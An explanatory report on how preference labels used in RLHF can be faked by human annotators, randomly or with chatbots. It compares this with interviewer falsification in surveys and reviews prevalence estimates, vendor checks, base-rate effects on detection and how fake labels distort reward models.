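# Detecting fabricated and machine-written labels in human feedback data

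## Preference labels, survey interviews and how each can be faked

A preference label is one person's recorded judgment of which of two outputs from an AI model is better. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy these labels in bulk and train on them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Software can check a sum or run a piece of code, so the labels matter most where no answer key exists, such as in judging which of two short stories is more engaging. The people who provide the labels, called annotators, include crowd workers and contracted experts. Many work through a vendor, a company that recruits them and sells their labels to AI developers. The practice has continued even as models have become much stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists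 "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to workers on data platforms.

The buyer of a preference label sees the recorded judgment but not how the annotator reached it. An annotator can click a button without reading anything, or paste both outputs into a chatbot and submit its answer. Survey researchers have written about a similar problem since at least 1945, when Leo Crespi described interviewers who cheat, and they have developed many methods for detecting invented interviews. How well those methods work on preference labels depends on how similar labeling is to interviewing.

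### From a prompt to a reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. In one example from its annotator guidelines, the user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 names Spain as the winner, on July 13 in Munich. Response 2 names England, on July 14 in Berlin. Spain won on July 14 in Berlin, so Response 1 has two mistakes and Response 2 has only one, but Response 2's mistake is about the winner, which is what the user asked for. The guidelines rank Response 1 higher.

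The dataset's prompts came from collections of real conversations with chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 wrote the two responses to each prompt. Annotators read both responses and scored them on a scale. Scores of −3, −2 and −1 meant that Response 1 was much better, better or slightly better, and 3, 2 and 1 meant the same for Response 2. There was no zero, but annotators could reject both responses as invalid using a separate option. They then justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could use search engines but not LLM tools. Three to five people annotated each pair independently. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another vendor, Translated, supplied those for other languages. More than 6,400 people took part.

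Some checks screen annotators before they label anything. NVIDIA required a relevant degree for the scientific prompts and software engineering experience for the code. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, when choosing labelers for its 2022 model InstructGPT, measured how often candidates agreed with its own researchers and set a soft cutoff at 75%. Other checks come after labelling. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset for which Scale AI put every annotation through automated checks and at least two human reviews, and NVIDIA then inspected the annotations itself.

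The last filter in the newer dataset keeps the three scores for each pair that lie closest together. If four annotators score the football pair −2, −2, −1 and +3, NVIDIA drops the +3, averages the other three to −1.67 and rounds to −2, so the final label is "Response 1 is better". If those three had still differed by more than two points, or if anyone had chosen the invalid option, NVIDIA would have removed the whole pair. Nobody finds out whether the annotator who gave the +3 misread the scale or never opened the responses. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They credit the filtering for part of that, so the figure is a better measure of the retained scores than of the workforce.

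The finished label goes into the training of a reward model, usually an LLM with an extra layer that produces a single number, the reward, in place of text. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give it in this form, with $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses and $r$ for the reward:

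$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The chance that a person prefers the first response depends only on how far its reward exceeds the reward of the second. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives as a feature of the method that nobody has to say how good a response is in absolute terms, because the reward model only has to rank each pair correctly. A chatbot then learns to produce responses that earn a high reward. When Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model this way, its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

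The formula has no term for the annotator. It treats every label as a sincere draw from what people prefer. Liu and colleagues add the missing term by assuming that an annotator either considers a pair carefully or flips a coin. Write $p$ for the chance that a careful person prefers the first response, and $\eta$ for the share of pairs that this annotator treats with care. The chance of a label in favour of the first response is then

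$$\eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

If 90% of careful annotators would prefer the first response, an annotator who is careful half of the time and guesses otherwise picks it 70% of the time, and one who always guesses picks it 50% of the time. A single label therefore gives almost no information about the annotator, so any statistical test needs many labels from the same person.

### The invented interview

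In a face-to-face survey, an interviewer receives a list of addresses or names, visits them, reads out a questionnaire and records the answers. The researchers see the completed questionnaires. An interviewer who would rather not make the visits can fill them in alone, which American survey researchers call "curbstoning". *Falsification in Surveys* (DeMatteis, Young and colleagues, 2020), a task force report for two American professional associations, distinguishes falsification from bad work by intent, which is hard to establish in practice. An interviewer may leave an adult off the list of household members in order to interview whoever is at home, but the interviewer may also have forgotten to ask a question, or the respondent may have forgotten to mention someone. The same omission in many households is stronger evidence of intent.

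Walzenbach (2021), in *Do Falsifiers Leave Traces?*, distinguishes interviews that are entirely invented from those in which the interviewer asks a few questions and makes up the remaining answers. Some interviewers also question a willing neighbour in place of the person selected, and no analysis of the answers will reveal that, because a real person gave them. Schwanhäuser (2024), in *Detecting Interviewer Falsification in Surveys*, describes interviewers who invent answers by picking at random, which tends to produce implausible combinations, or by imitating a "typical" respondent, which leaves subtler patterns. Others copy a real interview. DeMatteis and colleagues describe a case of copying in a South African study in which interviewers took finger-prick blood samples for HIV tests. The researchers expected about 30% of the women to test positive. Late in the fieldwork, all of one interviewer's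 respondents tested positive, and the laboratory found that the samples came from the same source.

Estimates of how common interviewer falsification is include only the cases that were caught. Walzenbach puts most estimates between under 1% and 7% of the data, though some exceed 50% for particular surveys, depending on supervision. At the US Census Bureau, repeat interviews between 1982 and 1987 found falsification rates of 0.4% to 6.5%, depending on the survey. In one of the worst cases, a 1997–98 Baltimore survey on sexually transmitted diseases, six interviewers had response rates of 54% to 85%, while their colleagues together had a rate of 31%. After checking, the researchers concluded that the six had falsified 49% of their 451 interviews.

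Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, call complete falsification rare, but three of the 98 interviewers in the German refugee survey they study were falsifiers, and they delivered 7.3% of the interviews with individuals. One of them accounted for 289 interviews, all of which count as invented, against a median of about 32 per interviewer. The other two began inventing interviews only in the second half of the fieldwork, so the invented share is somewhat below 7.3%. Faking is quick, so a survey's share of bad data can easily exceed its share of bad interviewers. Bergmann, Schuller and Malter (2019), in *Preventing interview falsifications during fieldwork*, could identify only a very small number of fabrications with certainty in a European panel survey on ageing, perhaps because there were few or because fabrication is hard to prove.

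Most explanations of faking start with working conditions. Crespi blamed long questionnaires and repetitive or antagonistic questions, which wear down an interviewer's morale until inventing answers seems the only practical way to finish. Crespi also blamed poor pay, and later authors point to heavy workloads, deadlines and a lack of support from fieldwork agencies. Walzenbach cites the view that "calculating cynics" who fake systematically are uncommon, and that most people who fake do so occasionally, when a situation gets difficult.

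Evidence on whether the way interviewers are paid affects falsification is mixed. DeMatteis and colleagues review a study that found no difference between telephone interviewers paid per interview and those paid per hour in how they handled questions that trigger follow-ups. In a German survey, face-to-face interviewers on piece rates recorded fewer names of respondents' friends and contacts than telephone interviewers on hourly pay, but the two groups also differed in how closely they were supervised. A laboratory experiment that randomly assigned pay schemes found no effect on real interviews, only on how people faked interviews when told to. The evidence that inexperience is a risk factor is stronger. Most studies find that new interviewers falsify more, and that experienced interviewers who cheat falsify smaller parts of the interview.

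Under the guidelines for the wider HelpSteer3 project, annotators rate each response on five scales, write a justification of 50 to 250 words for each response, and then give their preference with its own short explanation. Some annotators with a queue of these tasks will probably look for a shortcut, and a chatbot is an obvious one.

### Kinds of bad label

The crudest way to fabricate a label is to choose one at random. A constant or biased label is nearly as crude. It follows a fixed rule that requires no reading, such as always choosing the first response or always choosing the longer one. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) documents both kinds in a project that paid crowd workers to mark the political stance of Reddit posts. Agreement between workers was 0.746 and 0.710 in the first two batches, below the 0.80 or so that the researchers had expected. They found that several of the most prolific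 workers had labelled at random or by a fixed strategy, without reading the posts. All had met the platform's usual entry requirement of an approval rate of at least 98% over at least 1,000 past tasks. The researchers considered those ratings unreliable because many clients avoid rejecting bad work for fear of retaliation on review sites.

An annotator may duplicate labels by reusing a colleague's answers, recycling one written justification across many tasks, or submitting the same work from two accounts. Like a copied interview, a copied label can look sensible on its own because the original was a real judgment.

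A machine-written label is generated by an LLM and submitted by the annotator as a personal judgment. Unlike the other fakes, it comes from a system that did process the two responses, perhaps quite competently. But the buyer paid for human judgment and received LLM output, which it could have generated itself for less. DeMatteis and colleagues anticipated a version of this in survey research when they mentioned "machine-assisted" fabrication, in which software generates plausible records.

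An LLM-assisted label is one an annotator gives after seeing an LLM's suggestion. Whether that counts as misconduct depends on the project's rules. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment that deliberately showed annotators machine suggestions, as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighting already in place, and compared their labels with those of people who saw none. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes another large preference dataset, mentions guidelines for human annotators that cover LLM use. NVIDIA banned LLM assistance. No definition quite settles the case of an annotator who reads both responses, asks a chatbot and adopts its answer after a moment's thought.

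Fabricated and machine-written labels have to be distinguished from honest disagreement, which is common in preference data. *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, compares judgments on 300 prompts with two responses each. Human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of them, so they differed on about one comparison in five with no suggestion of cheating. LLMs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. A check that rewards agreement may therefore favour an annotator who pastes in machine answers over one who judges the responses independently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preference datasets ought to preserve human disagreement, because averaging it away hides the fact that people want different things.

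Whole workforces can also differ honestly. In the NVIDIA data, scores from Scale AI's annotators cluster around −2 and +2, while those from Translated's annotators cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor trains people to give firmer verdicts, though they note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. A test that compared every annotator with the overall average would flag thousands of people who had followed their instructions.

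People also make honest errors because they get tired, misjudge a technical answer or hit the wrong key. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but that figure combines mistakes, carelessness and differences of taste, so it is not a rate of fraud.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The two industries line up fairly well.

| Survey | Preference data |
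|---|---|
| Researcher who commissions the survey | AI developer |
| Survey organization | Vendor |
| Interviewer | Annotator |
| Interview, with its many answers | Batch of labels |
| Respondent | No separate person |

Economists would describe both kinds of faking as moral hazard: one party pays for effort that it cannot observe, and the other has to make the effort. Schwanhäuser uses that framework for interviewers, and Liu and colleagues use it for annotators. A questionnaire gives an analyst dozens of answers to examine, while a label gives one number and perhaps a sentence, so an interview is best compared with a batch of labels. NVIDIA's 40,476 published comparisons have three to five labels each, spread over 6,400 people, which averages roughly 20 to 30 labels per person. That is a lower bound because it excludes the comparisons that the filters removed, and some annotators surely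 did far more than others, but it is still little material for a statistical test.

The main difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that a survey interview involves a respondent who can confirm whether it took place. Survey organizations routinely telephone respondents to check about 5% to 15% of cases. The check is fallible, because respondents forget and honest interviewers then fall under suspicion, but it tests whether an actual event happened. With preference labels, the annotator is both worker and respondent, so no one else can confirm the judgment. Asking the annotator to label the same pair again shows whether the answers are consistent, but someone who follows a fixed rule or consults the same chatbot twice can also be very consistent.

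This also changes the faker's task. An interviewer who invents an interview has to guess how a stranger would answer, and many of the statistical methods rely on errors in those guesses. An annotator doesn't have to imitate anyone, and somebody could sincerely hold any preference between two adequate responses. DeMatteis and colleagues explicitly exclude cheating by respondents, such as one person filling in a web survey several times to collect the payments. That exclusion matters for preference data because annotators resemble paid online respondents about as much as they resemble interviewers.

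### What a flag is worth

Most statistical detection methods give each worker a score and flag those above some threshold. Two rates describe the results: the share of cheaters flagged and the share of honest workers flagged, called the false-positive rate. Vendors most want to know the chance that a flagged worker cheated, which also depends on the base rate, or how common cheating is among all workers.

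Take a hypothetical vendor with 1,000 annotators, 5% of whom fabricate labels. A test catches 90% of the fabricators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 45 of the 50 fabricators. It also flags 5% of the 950 honest annotators, which is about 48 people. So slightly more than half of the people on the list did nothing wrong, although the test sounds accurate. With the same test and a different base rate, the list looks quite different:

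| Share who fabricate | Fabricators flagged | Honest people flagged | Flagged people who fabricate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 5% | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen cheater as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest worker, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the test in the example only flags or doesn't flag each person, its AUC is 0.925. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it stays at 0.925 in every row of the table, including the one where 85% of the flagged people are honest. A study in which half the records are fake, as in some laboratory studies of interviewers, can therefore report an excellent AUC without showing how well the method would work where fakes are rare.

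Walzenbach therefore treats statistical indicators as a way to choose whom to examine more closely, not as a replacement for outside checks. A second test helps a good deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Applied to the 93 people on the list, a second test with the same error rates would again flag about 40 of the fabricators but only two or three of the honest annotators. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because an honest annotator who works fast and writes tersely may fail a timing test and a test of written justifications for the same reason, in which case the second flag adds very little information.

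## How often annotators submit machine-written work, and what vendors do about it

The chance that a flagged label is machine-written depends on the base rate, the share of all labels that are machine-written, so a vendor needs a rough estimate of that rate. Most research on this has looked at written answers on crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people do small paid tasks. The estimates run from 1% to more than 80%, largely because researchers counted different things in different places.

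### The first estimates, from 2023

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a dollar per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The task came from an experiment that predated chatbots, so the team already had 128 summaries that people had certainly written. They generated another 320 with ChatGPT, using the same instructions, and trained a small language model to tell the two kinds apart. The model correctly classified 99% of the examples held out from training.

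The classifier gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being synthetic. A cutoff of 50% flagged 21 of them (46%), and a cutoff of 98% flagged 15 (33%). The headline range of 33–46% comes from these two cutoffs and leaves out sampling error. The 95% confidence intervals around the two estimates together span 20% to 61%. As a check, the team logged whether workers pasted text. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

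The next month, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to more than 160 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, and estimated that 33% to 35% used LLMs (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three requests (none, an appeal to use one's own words, or a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT) with three obstacles (none, an image in place of the text, or disabled copy and paste). With no request or obstacle, the classifier's estimate of LLM use was 27.6%. It fell to about 16% when the direct instruction came with either obstacle.

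The team measured LLM use in three ways, and the results for the direct instruction on its own are quite different:

| Measure | No request, no obstacle | Direct instruction only |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Workers' own admission | 15.8% | 3.0% |
| Implausible speed or pasted traces of ChatGPT's interface | 10.9% | 7.1% |

Admissions fell by about four fifths, while the classifier's estimate barely changed. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 80 workers, but the instruction seems to have done more to stop people admitting LLM use than to stop them using LLMs. Across all nine versions, speed and pasted traces exposed 31 workers as LLM users, and only 11 of them admitted it. Checking quality wouldn't have helped much either, because summaries classified as synthetic kept more of the abstract's essential keywords than the others did (40% against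 31%).

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Surveys that ask people directly have produced a similar figure. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used an LLM for open-ended survey questions. Fewer than 10% said they did so very frequently. Many people may have used an LLM at least once even if they wrote nearly all of their answers themselves.

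In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) show that the share of workers who have ever used an LLM can be far higher than the share of submissions involving one. They studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an earlier, unrelated study. They matched the times of the chats to the workers' Prolific records to look for LLM use in 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. An LLM judged whether each overlapping chat had contributed to an answer, and its judgments agreed fairly well with human judgments on a sample of 100 submissions (a kappa of 0.76). About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had used it in only 7,100 submissions (1.0%). That rate showed no detectable rise over more than three years.

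Both figures can be true because these workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Twenty-one of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or roughly 217 apiece, while the other 387 averaged fewer than seven. This concentration makes the problem easier for vendors to address, because the heaviest users leave the most evidence and removing a few of them would eliminate most of the assisted submissions.

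The answers in this study are also closer to preference labels than those in the earlier studies. About 53% of the chatbot-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% involved something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation.

The 1% figure could be too low or too high. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and about three quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. But they deliberately chose frequent ChatGPT users, and a chat during a task doesn't prove that the worker submitted the chatbot's answer. They also counted assistance whether or not the study allowed it. Assistance was more likely on tasks that were longer or paid more. Comparing two long responses and justifying the choice probably takes longer than many questionnaires, so the rate among annotators could well be higher.

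The same team surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers about whether they had ever used AI on a study. Of those asked directly, 11% said yes. Others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true. Some lists included a statement about using LLMs on a study, and by comparing the average counts with and without it, the researchers estimated that 14% had done so. Even that estimate looks low, because about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if they behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole group would have used it on a study.

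Rates of suspected LLM use can differ greatly between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using an LLM. This flagged 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the MTurk group. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have belonged to one operation. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but that is only four fewer people than in the first Prolific group. They could not independently confirm who had used an LLM.

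Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answered correctly, yet only 67% of the suspected LLM users got it right, compared with 91% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people pasted in machine-written prose and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. A preference annotator who worked this way would attach a machine-written justification to a random label.

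Studies that define suspected machine use more loosely report higher rates. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. People also copy text for innocent reasons, such as looking up a word. In the main study, the team blocked pasting but still logged attempts, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

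These figures all concern people who consult a chatbot. An AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, could complete the whole task. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, found automation in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses resembled scripted bots more than LLMs. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not made the detector available to them.

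*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been distracted humans. In Prolific's own testing, a set of visual puzzles designed to catch agents also flagged 29% of real people (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*).

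### What researchers do with suspect answers

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen LLM use in their data. This figure counts researchers, so someone who saw one suspicious answer in a thousand counts the same as someone who saw a whole batch. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Participation was voluntary, and researchers who worry about LLMs were probably more likely to take part.

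The 44 relied mainly on judgment, and only five used automated detectors. Twenty-eight cited an AI-like writing style, and 28 cited unusually fast completion. Fewer cited fluent but generic answers (19), close similarity between different workers' answers (14) or leftover formatting symbols (14). Nine had the strongest evidence, workers who volunteered that they had used AI.

Fast completion is a less reliable sign of LLM use than its popularity suggests. In the journal version of the 2023 Prolific experiments, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, workers who admitted using an LLM finished about 22% faster than the rest. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected LLM users took longer than other participants, with a median of ten minutes versus six, but the difference was not statistically significant.

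When they found suspect answers, 25 of the 44 researchers excluded them, 12 kept them with a warning label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six included them without special treatment. Researchers could report more than one of these actions. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers, and 13 took no action against them. Most of the evidence was stylistic, so some of the blocked workers may have written their answers themselves.

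### Dismissals among AI contractors

Evidence from inside the AI industry comes mostly from journalists. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes work that hundreds of contractors do for OpenAI. They read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, write a summary of what the user wants, then rate several possible responses and write critiques of them.

The following week Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. According to one internal document cited in the article, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Another sets rules for contractors who review their colleagues' work. Reviewers are told to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue" when deciding whether a colleague used AI. They may not use GPTZero or any other AI-detection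 tool, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable, and they may not use AI themselves, even for translation. They also must not tell a colleague why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

The evidence of what happens in practice is anonymous testimony. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said that people had lost work for using AI. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had got caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Of these signs, only speed applies to a rating submitted without written text.

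Two of Cox's interviewees worked for Mercor, a vendor that hires experts to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using LLMs to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. The statement Cox quotes doesn't explain what counts as confirmation or how many people Mercor has removed.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, described either ignoring the responses and choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Cox does not say this person worked on an OpenAI project. Neither habit involves a chatbot, so a search for AI use would miss both. But they would look different in the data, because when there are two responses to choose from, random labels agree with a careful colleague's about half the time, and deliberately reversed labels agree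 less often.

*Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) contains the most direct report of machine-written ratings, relayed from a *Wall Street Journal* article. A Mercor spokeswoman told the newspaper that some contractors had used AI to rate the outputs of AI models, and that contractors have to install time-tracking software. The account includes no numbers.

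Some supervisors at another vendor, Scale AI, did get advice to check entries with a detector called ZeroGPT. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an *Inc.* magazine report on the company, which is one of NVIDIA's two vendors. Internal documents from a project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024 list "GPT-generated thought processes" as one kind of spam, alongside gibberish and false information. Former contractors said that many spammers were still paid. Scale AI disputed the story's accuracy and said it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

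### Platform rules and published checks

Prolific tells participants not to use AI unless a task instructs them to. Since May 2025 it has also offered researchers an automated check that, according to Gordon, examines more than 15 behaviours, such as pasting and switching browser tabs. In the company's own tests, 98.7% of the answers it flagged involved AI, and its false-positive rate was 0.6%.

The 98.7% would not hold where AI use is rare. Suppose 1% of submissions involve AI, as Sehgal and colleagues found, and the check catches every one. Out of 10,000 submissions, it would correctly flag 100. With a false-positive rate of 0.6%, it would also flag about 59 of the 9,900 honest ones, so 63% of the flags would be right. Prolific tells participants that flags can be wrong and describes a flag as a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision.

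Researchers rarely penalize anyone for using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, nearly the same rate as for other submissions. In 60 cases the chat included study instructions that prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60.

Prolific applies the LLM check only to free-text questions, which is a more basic limitation for preference data. The company's separate bot check covers every type of question, but it looks for automated behaviour, so it is not designed to catch someone who reads a chatbot's verdict on another screen and clicks the matching button.

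*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a labelling study, describes a ban on AI, a block on browser agents, and an interface that flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of an item. The researchers discarded the flagged labels. Watching for copying can catch chatbot use even when the label is a single click, because the annotator still has to get the item into the chatbot. An annotator who took a screenshot or photographed the screen would avoid the flag.

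Some developers let annotators use LLMs. NVIDIA prohibited them, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a preference dataset whose annotators could consult search engines and leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. They followed strict guidelines that varied with the type of task and how objective or controversial the comparison was. To save time, LLMs also checked the more objective comparisons in batches beforehand, although annotators generally still read the responses.

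### Why there is no rate for preference labels

How well these estimates apply to preference labels is mostly guesswork. A chatbot saves an annotator less work on a bare label than on a summary, because a label takes only a click. But it can still spare them from reading two long responses, and a click is much harder to trace than a paragraph. Where a project requires written justifications, an annotator might choose a response honestly and have an LLM write the explanation. A test of the prose couldn't distinguish that person from someone who had an LLM do the whole task.

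The number of annotators dismissed is no better as a measure. It leaves out those who weren't caught, may include some who did nothing wrong, and rises when a vendor searches harder. A vendor that removes 50 people may have more annotators submitting machine-written work than one that removes five, or it may have better reviewers.

Detection errors can distort an estimate a great deal even when the sample is large. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of annotators submit machine-written labels. A test catches a share $s$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. The share it flags in total is

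$$q = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If the test flags 8% of annotators, catches 60% of offenders and wrongly flags 5% of honest people, the true share of offenders is about 5%. If it flags the same 8% but catches only 30% of offenders and never flags an honest person, the true share is about 27%. For written answers, researchers can estimate $f$ by running the test on text from before ChatGPT. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) makes a similar comparison across seven survey studies and finds significantly more apparently machine-written answers after 2022 than before. To find both $s$ and $f$ for preference labels, a vendor would need labels whose origin it already knew. It could get these by paying some annotators to use a chatbot and supervising others while they worked without one.

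## What faked labels do to a dataset and to the model trained on it

Even a vendor that knew exactly how many of its labels were fake wouldn't know how much harm they did, because that also depends on which responses the fakers chose. Suppose a share $p$ of careful annotators would prefer response A to response B. Fake labels make up a share $e$ of the total, and the fakers pick A at a rate $q$. The share of all labels that favour A is then

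$$(1-e)\,p + e\,q.$$

If a pair where $p$ is 0.7 gets 100 labels and half are fake, the 50 genuine labels include 35 for A. If the fakers click at random, they add 25, and A still wins with 60. If they paste the responses into chatbots that pick A only 20% of the time, they add 10, and A loses with 45. The last column below shows the reward difference between A and B that a Bradley-Terry model would fit to each result.

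| Source of the fake half | $q$ | Share of labels for A | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes | – | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Random clicks | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots that usually pick B | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Chatbots that usually pick A | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

Random labels pull the result towards 50% but never past it, so they can't reverse the order. They do waste money, because A's lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 10, and a buyer then needs roughly four times as many labels to tell it from chance. If the fakes favour B, buying more labels only makes the buyer more confident in the wrong answer.

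When $q$ is below 0.5, the order reverses once the fake share exceeds $(p-0.5)/(p-q)$, which is 40% in this example. If only 55% of careful annotators prefer A, the order reverses at 14% with the same chatbots.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use an equivalent formula to examine the possibility that distressing work changes which responses annotators prefer. They have no data showing that it does, but their calculations also apply to fake labels. A bias that raises the preference rate for one response in a pair from 50% to 53% changes the fitted reward difference by only 0.12. Training a chatbot against that reward can enlarge the effect. In the idealized case, the odds of the favoured response rise by a factor of $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\lambda$ is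 0.1, the odds more than triple.

### What invented interviews do to survey results

Bredl, Storfinger and Menold conclude in *A Literature Review of Methods to Detect Fabricated Survey Data* that interviewers who fabricate data usually match the simple percentages in real data but struggle to reproduce relationships among several variables. For example, an interviewer may know roughly how many people have jobs but still get the link between age, training and pay wrong.

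DeMatteis and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Landrock in which 78 interviewers conducted about nine real interviews each, then invented others in a laboratory from a few demographic details. The real and invented data had similar means and proportions, but the invented data did worse at reproducing relationships that social science theories predict.

Bredl and colleagues write that invented interviews can severely distort multivariate results even when they make up only about 5% of a survey. They cite Schräpler and Wagner's 2005 study of a German household panel. In that study, according to DeMatteis and colleagues, including the fake data, which made up 2.1% of the total, lowered the estimated effect of years of training on income by 40%.

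The usual counterexample is a 1991 study by Schnell, in which university students and staff invented 220 interviews, or 7.2% of the data. In their reviews, Bredl and colleagues cite it as evidence that fakes don't necessarily distort multivariate results, but DeMatteis and colleagues say the fakes did affect its regressions, though they didn't significantly affect its descriptive statistics. Either way, 5% isn't a meaningful threshold, since the damage depends on the analysis and on how the fakes differ from real answers.

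Fake answers can also shift simple averages if there are enough of them and they differ enough from the true ones. In a simulation by DeMatteis and colleagues, true incomes average $50,000 and invented ones $80,000. When 20% of the interviews are invented, the survey's average rises to $56,000, as the mixture formula predicts, but when 1% are invented, it barely changes.

Like a regression, a reward model learns which features of a response go with being chosen. A vendor that checks only whether annotators pick the first response about as often as expected doesn't test those relationships, and fakers tend to get that rate right.

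The comparison is inexact because in preference data the two responses are real and only the outcome is fake. DeMatteis and colleagues show that adding errors to the outcome alone doesn't change a regression slope, provided the errors are unrelated to the true values. But a random click replaces the judgment rather than adding error to it, so the estimated effect shrinks in proportion to the share of random labels.

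### Experiments with random errors

Researchers usually imitate bad labels by reversing some of the labels in a dataset. If each pair has a right answer, a random click picks it half the time, so making 30% of labels random is equivalent to reversing 15% of them. Reversing 50% of the labels leaves no information in them.

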